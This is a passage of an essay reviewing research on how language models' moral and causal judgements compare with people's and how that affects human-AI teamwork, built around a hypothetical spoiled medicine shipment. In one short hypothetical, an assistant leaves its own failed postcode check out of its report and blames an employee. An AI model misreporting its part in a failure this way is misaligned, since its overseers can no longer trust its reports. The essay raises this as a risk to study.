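Deception is also harder to classify. In one story, a woman recovering from a heart attack will die if she gets upset. Her son has broken his leg, and her sister has to decide whether to hide this from her. Most people said the sister was morally required to deceive her. In stories of this type, GPT-4 gave that answer less often than people did, and Almeida and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI deliberately steered the model. A developer could reasonably want a model to be more reluctant to deceive than people are, especially if the model itself might do the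 deceiving. But that would be the developer's moral decision, and neither the human answers nor the model's can justify it.

Almeida and colleagues point out that people tend to favour their own group, and that some philosophers argue our moral instincts have not kept up with our technology. A very capable system that shared those instincts perfectly could be dangerous *because* it agreed with us. But a developer who corrects people's moral views on their behalf takes a decision away from them, and democratic ideals are a reason to keep the system close to what people think.

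### Whose judgements?

So far "people" has meant the participants in experiments, who were often Americans recruited online. The largest source of moral judgements from elsewhere is the Moral Machine, an experiment by Awad and colleagues. Visitors to its website chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, and it collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

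Jin and colleagues turned these dilemmas into 460 short texts, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. They measured six preferences for sparing one group over another: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and high-status people over low-status people. Each preference is the proportion of cases in which the model spares the group named first. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six proportions and the human ones, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6.

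The match varied between languages, but for most models it had almost no relation to the number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used the same website's dilemmas in ten languages and got a very different result for one of these models, Llama 3 70B. Its answers were the furthest from people's of all the models they could analyse. Its answers favoured saving fewer lives over more, pets over humans, low-status people over high-status people, and passengers over pedestrians.

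This is close to the opposite of what most people chose, which suggests a misunderstanding. Vida and colleagues told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose scenario 1 or 2, where its choice meant running over the people in that scenario. A model that instead answered with the group to save would appear to have all its preferences backwards. Jin and colleagues had the models complete a sentence about whom the car "should save", which leaves less room for this mistake. Vida and colleagues did not try other instructions, so this explanation is a guess, but the two studies together are a reason to be cautious about attributing strange values to a model based on one prompt.

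The original Moral Machine research found three broad groups of countries, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The models that Vida and colleagues tested showed different preferences in different languages, but none reproduced these groups. A person who asks for advice in Korean and then in French might get different answers, and these may not reflect what Koreans or French people think.

Language is also a rough stand-in for culture. Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, Angola and Portugal, and in this study Spanish was the only language in the Southern group. Adding a description of the people to the prompt may not solve the problem. When Wu and Dreher gave models the demographic profiles of their two human samples, the models' ratings hardly changed.

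### What a majority label hides

Many tests, including Big-Bench Hard, keep only the majority verdict on each story. If people split 51 to 49 in favour of yes, a model that says yes with complete confidence gets full marks, although nearly half of them would disagree. The label is also mostly luck, because if 51% of a population would say yes, a sample of 25 people will have a majority for "no" about 46% of the time.

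One alternative is to compare the whole distribution of answers. On the 51–49 story, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 then matches people exactly, and one that gives it a probability of 1 is off by 49 points. In Jin and colleagues' study, this kind of comparison showed that GPT-4o mini, the model furthest from people, tended to give absolute answers where people only leaned one way. For example, it always spared humans over pets, whereas some people choose the pets.

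But a model's distribution of answers can be close to the human one for bad reasons. Suppose that, on each of six preferences, people spare the group named first in the preference 60% of the time. A model that always spared that group would have a misalignment score of about 0.98. Jin and colleagues presented every dilemma in both orders, so a model that always chose whichever group came first in the text would spare each group 50% of the time and score about 0.24. Its score would be much closer to human even though it ignored who was in the road. Vida and colleagues found a similar result in practice. Three models that answered more or less at random came closer to the human results than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, because human preferences were moderate and random answers show no preference. The comparison is therefore informative only if it is made story by story or alongside the weight of each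 factor.

Matching the distribution of human answers also suits some uses better than others. If 51% of people say yes to a moral question, a company that wants simulated survey respondents needs 51 of every 100 to say yes. An assistant that said yes to 51 of every 100 users who asked that question would be choosing each user's answer at random. It could do better by telling all of them that opinion is evenly divided, and why.

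Researchers also have to choose which population the model should describe. If 80% of people in one country approve of an act and 20% do in another of equal size, the pooled figure is 50%. A model that matched that figure would be off by 30 points for each country.

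## Working with people: shared judgement and useful difference

A language model used at work has to work well with particular people rather than match the opinions of a whole country. That should be easier if it judges events as those people do. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, argue that a computer becomes a partner in thinking, and not just a tool, when it and its user understand each other and both work from the same accurate picture of the world. They propose building explicit models of how people think, plan and make mistakes into such systems, because systems that only imitate human text don't reliably simulate human thinking. The paper reports no experiment, so evidence for the benefits has to come from other work.

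### One ruined shipment, two errors

Suppose a supplier sends a hospital a box of medicine that must stay cold. The packing checklist requires four ice packs, which keep the box cold for two days. Dana, in the warehouse, puts in two, which keep it cold for one. Luis, in dispatch, mistypes the postcode, as dispatchers often do, and the box takes two days to arrive instead of one. The medicine is ruined, though either four ice packs or the right postcode would have saved it. Ruth, who manages them both, asks an AI assistant what went wrong.

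Both errors pass the but-for test, but Ruth will probably think first of Dana, who ignored a required checklist. If Dana's packing has a normality of 0.1 and Luis's slip 0.6, Icard's formula gives them causal strengths of 0.96 and 0.46.

### Predicting the assistant and following its explanations

If the assistant picks out causes the way Ruth does, she can guess what its reports will cover and when she needs to look further. If it always named the most recent event as the cause, she would have to learn that habit before she could use the reports.

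People already assume, wrongly, that a model's strengths and weaknesses go together as a person's do. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research showing that people use a model's answers to judge what else it can do, much as they would with a person. When people gave more weight to wrong answers, simpler models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4. The large models' good answers could lead people to trust them on related questions that the models then got wrong. For example, Ruth might see the assistant sort out a complicated customs dispute and assume that it can also check a postcode.

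A system that makes human-like mistakes may be easier to predict. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested this in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, in experiments with 901 participants. Participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their date again. The researchers built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind was wrong on questions that most people get wrong, another on questions that most people get right, and a third at random. Participants first answered 25 questions with feedback, so they could learn where their aid went wrong. They rated the aids with human-like errors as more predictable, more useful and, wrongly, more accurate. The ratings don't show whether participants could actually predict what the aids would do.

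Shared judgement should also make explanations shorter. Ruth wants to hear about the ice packs and the postcode, because she could have expected those to be different and can do something about them. She doesn't need to read about the heat, the road or the hospital's order, though they also contributed to the loss.

### Working out what people want and know

The best answer also depends on why Ruth is asking and what she knows. If she has already heard that the box was late, only the ice packs are news to her. If she has to write to the hospital, she needs to know about both the postcode and the ice packs. To work this out, the assistant needs a realistic idea of how people behave.

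In one experiment in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, for example $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers had human answers to 9,831 such problems. On the simplest theory, a perfectly rational player always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people had been.

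In a second experiment, the models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. Taking one sweet and giving up two others suggests a stronger liking than taking one when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87. These results are consistent with the first experiment because people, like the models, assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest treating matching people's expectations and matching their behaviour as separate goals.

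Ruth and the assistant might both assume that Dana took a calculated risk to save ice packs, when in fact Dana lost count. Their agreement would make the wrong explanation feel obvious. The assistant might also predict that a reminder about the cost of ruined medicine will be enough to prevent another mistake, when a tired packer will miscount again.

Newer models may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases in economic decisions. More advanced models gave more human-like responses on tasks about preferences, while advanced, large models often gave rational responses on tasks about beliefs. However, the study tested the models' own responses rather than their predictions about people.

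Representing things as people do may also help a model learn what a team wants from a few corrections. In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models by how closely their measures of similarity between pairs of things matched people's. Both the most and the least human-like models learned well from a few examples, while those in between did worse. Human-like representations therefore seem to be one way to learn quickly, but not the only one. Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths later reported that simulated agents with more human-like representations learned human values more safely and generalised them better.

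### Assigning responsibility

Ruth also has to decide who should answer for the loss. If the assistant writes that Luis "caused the delay", she may take this to mean he is to blame. A report in terms they both understand would separate three questions: whose action contributed, who broke a rule, and who could have foreseen the loss. Both employees contributed, but only Dana broke a rule. Luis could hardly have foreseen the loss, because he didn't know about the ice packs. If Ruth disagrees, she can then point to the specific part.

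This becomes harder when the assistant is one of the contributors. Suppose it had checked Luis's postcode and approved it. People seem inclined not to blame the machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of group games, most participants with a teammate labelled as AI said that it had contributed to the group's success and that they wouldn't blame it for failures. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) found that when an expert working with AI made an error, people trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The study did not test whether the two effects differed, so it only suggests that such errors reduce trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

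An assistant that had learned to assign blame this way would name Luis and leave out its own failed check. Ruth would probably accept the report, and the check would fail again.

### What a like-minded partner misses

The same problem arises with the two human errors. If Ruth and the assistant both settle on Dana as the cause because she broke a rule, Ruth will retrain the packers and never look at the postcodes. Preventing either error would prevent this kind of loss, so it makes sense to tackle the one that costs less to prevent. That may well be the postcode error, since software can compare the postcode with the street name. An assistant that didn't share Ruth's focus on rule-breaking might point this out.

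A partner who shares a person's biases generally won't correct them. Most newer models lack the biases that students showed in the collider experiments, and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* suggests that these models could therefore complement people. However, it leaves tests of people and models working together to future research.

### When two judges are better than one

A partner who makes different mistakes helps only if someone can tell which of the two is wrong when they disagree. Suppose Ruth and the assistant each inspect the records of 100 late boxes and judge whether the medicine is still usable. A laboratory later tests the boxes and finds that each of them judged 80 correctly. Ruth keeps their shared answer when they agree and has to choose between their answers when they disagree. The last three columns show the number of correct final decisions if she sides with the right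 judge in a quarter, half or three quarters of the disagreements.

| Their mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | A quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| are independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 72 | 80 | 88 |
| never coincide | 60 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

A second judge who makes the same mistakes as the first neither helps nor hurts. When the two make different mistakes, the pair does better than either judge alone only if Ruth picks the right side in more than half of their disagreements, and it does worse if she picks badly.

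The requirement is stricter when one judge is better. If the assistant judges 90 out of 100 boxes correctly and Ruth 70, with independent mistakes, they disagree on 34 boxes, and the assistant is right about 27 of those. Ruth must choose correctly in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements, or about 79%, to do better than she would by always following the assistant.

Judges often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* by treating evidence as separate clues and measuring what share of the AI's clues the person already has. By their formula, two judges who are each right 75% of the time and combine their evidence perfectly reach about 83% accuracy if they share no clues, 78% if they share half, and still 75% if they share them all.

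If Ruth and the assistant have both read the same delivery log, the assistant's agreement with her adds little, but she may treat it as independent confirmation. Psychologists call this correlation neglect, and it can make a more accurate assistant worse for the team. Suppose Ruth alone is right 75% of the time and the assistant has only clues she already has. If she counts those clues twice, an assistant that is right 59% of the time lowers her accuracy slightly, to 74.2%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it a little more, to 73.8%.

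Kong and colleagues also show that giving an AI more clues from the same pool doesn't, on average, reduce the share of its clues that the person already has. Developers would have to train it to supply what the person lacks.

### What happens in human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is closely related to Cohen's *d*.

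| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … on tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … on tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

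People usually did better with the AI's help, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate how relative skill matters with two tasks from one earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the teams sided with whichever was right in about 60% of disagreements over hotel reviews, but needed 69% to match the AI alone. For birds, they did so in about 86% of disagreements and needed only 61% to match people alone.

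These experiments predate current models. If the AI is now more often the better partner, the same pattern implies that teams will more often do worse than the AI alone. Kong and colleagues analysed existing data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Across both models, AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it.

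Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro's analysis, which casts some doubt on the idea that Ruth will benefit from hearing about the right causes. But most participants had no way to find out whether an explanation was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, teams tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

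If explanations need feedback to be useful, moral and causal judgements are at a disadvantage. Ruth can find out from a laboratory whether a box of medicine was usable, and if she changes the postcode software, she can count the late boxes afterwards. But she can't learn from any later event whether she was right to reprimand Dana.

### Experiments that vary the similarity

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues directly compared aids that made human-like mistakes with aids that made opposite mistakes. When an aid disagreed with participants, they were more likely to change their answer if its mistakes were human-like. But such aids seldom disagreed with them. The aids with opposite mistakes disagreed far more often, so they changed more answers overall and improved accuracy slightly more. They also fell further short of the improvement they could have produced, because participants rejected so much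 of their good advice. A partner's differences are therefore useful only if people take its advice, which they do more readily when the partner seems like them.

A different kind of similarity concerns confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an online card game with 703 participants. In each round, the player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random and said how confident they were. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. The researchers call the two confidences aligned if the real chance of red never falls when either the player or the AI becomes surer of red.

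The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see extra black cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied. When their first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the least aligned group. In a fourth group, the researchers left the cards misleading but adjusted the AI's confidence to fit how players responded, which improved results by only about 2 points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that aligned confidence makes it possible to learn more quickly when to rely on an AI.

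Partners can be aligned in this sense and still disagree. Alignment requires each partner's confidence to remain informative once the other's is known. Two identical judges would meet this requirement trivially, but two judges with different evidence can also meet it. If Ruth and the assistant were aligned in this way, she could take her own confidence seriously when she was sure and the assistant was unsure.

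People's beliefs about a partner also affect how well a team works, whatever the partner's judgement is like. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams that thought they had an AI teammate performed worse than all-human teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling the supposed AI. The gap widened as the task became harder.

### Moral advice

People readily take moral advice from language models. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems, which sometimes favoured sacrificing one person and sometimes opposed it. Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy,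 thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. People's willingness to accept such advice is a reason for caution, because high ratings don't show that advice is right and inconsistent advice can't all be right.

Do people want an adviser who agrees with them? Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about what to do from agreement about why. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers answered each one. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, they said:

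| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | go to the party | being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | go to the party | it strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares reasons only | stay at home | friendships last if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite. Collins and colleagues similarly say that good partners in scientific collaboration share values but bring new ideas.

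This result should be interpreted cautiously because Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. Someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home and prepare, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing actually agreed with them. The study also left out a fourth possible adviser, with the opposite decision and the opposite values, so it can't show whether people would welcome disagreement regardless of the reasons behind it.

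Participants no longer had a clear favourite when they chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. Participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks, which may account for some of the shift. They declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. Both roles involved the same six tasks, so the difference is probably due to the loss of control.

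Park and colleagues measured whom people preferred, but not whether they made better decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did measure decisions, but only about cards. None of these experiments varied how human-like an assistant's choice of causes was and measured the effect on the team's performance. An experiment based on Ruth's case could do this. Managers would read reports on a series of failures from an assistant that names either the rule-breaker or the error that is cheapest to prevent, and then choose what to fix. Simulated shipments would show which managers prevented more losses, and a questionnaire would show which assistant they had wanted to keep.
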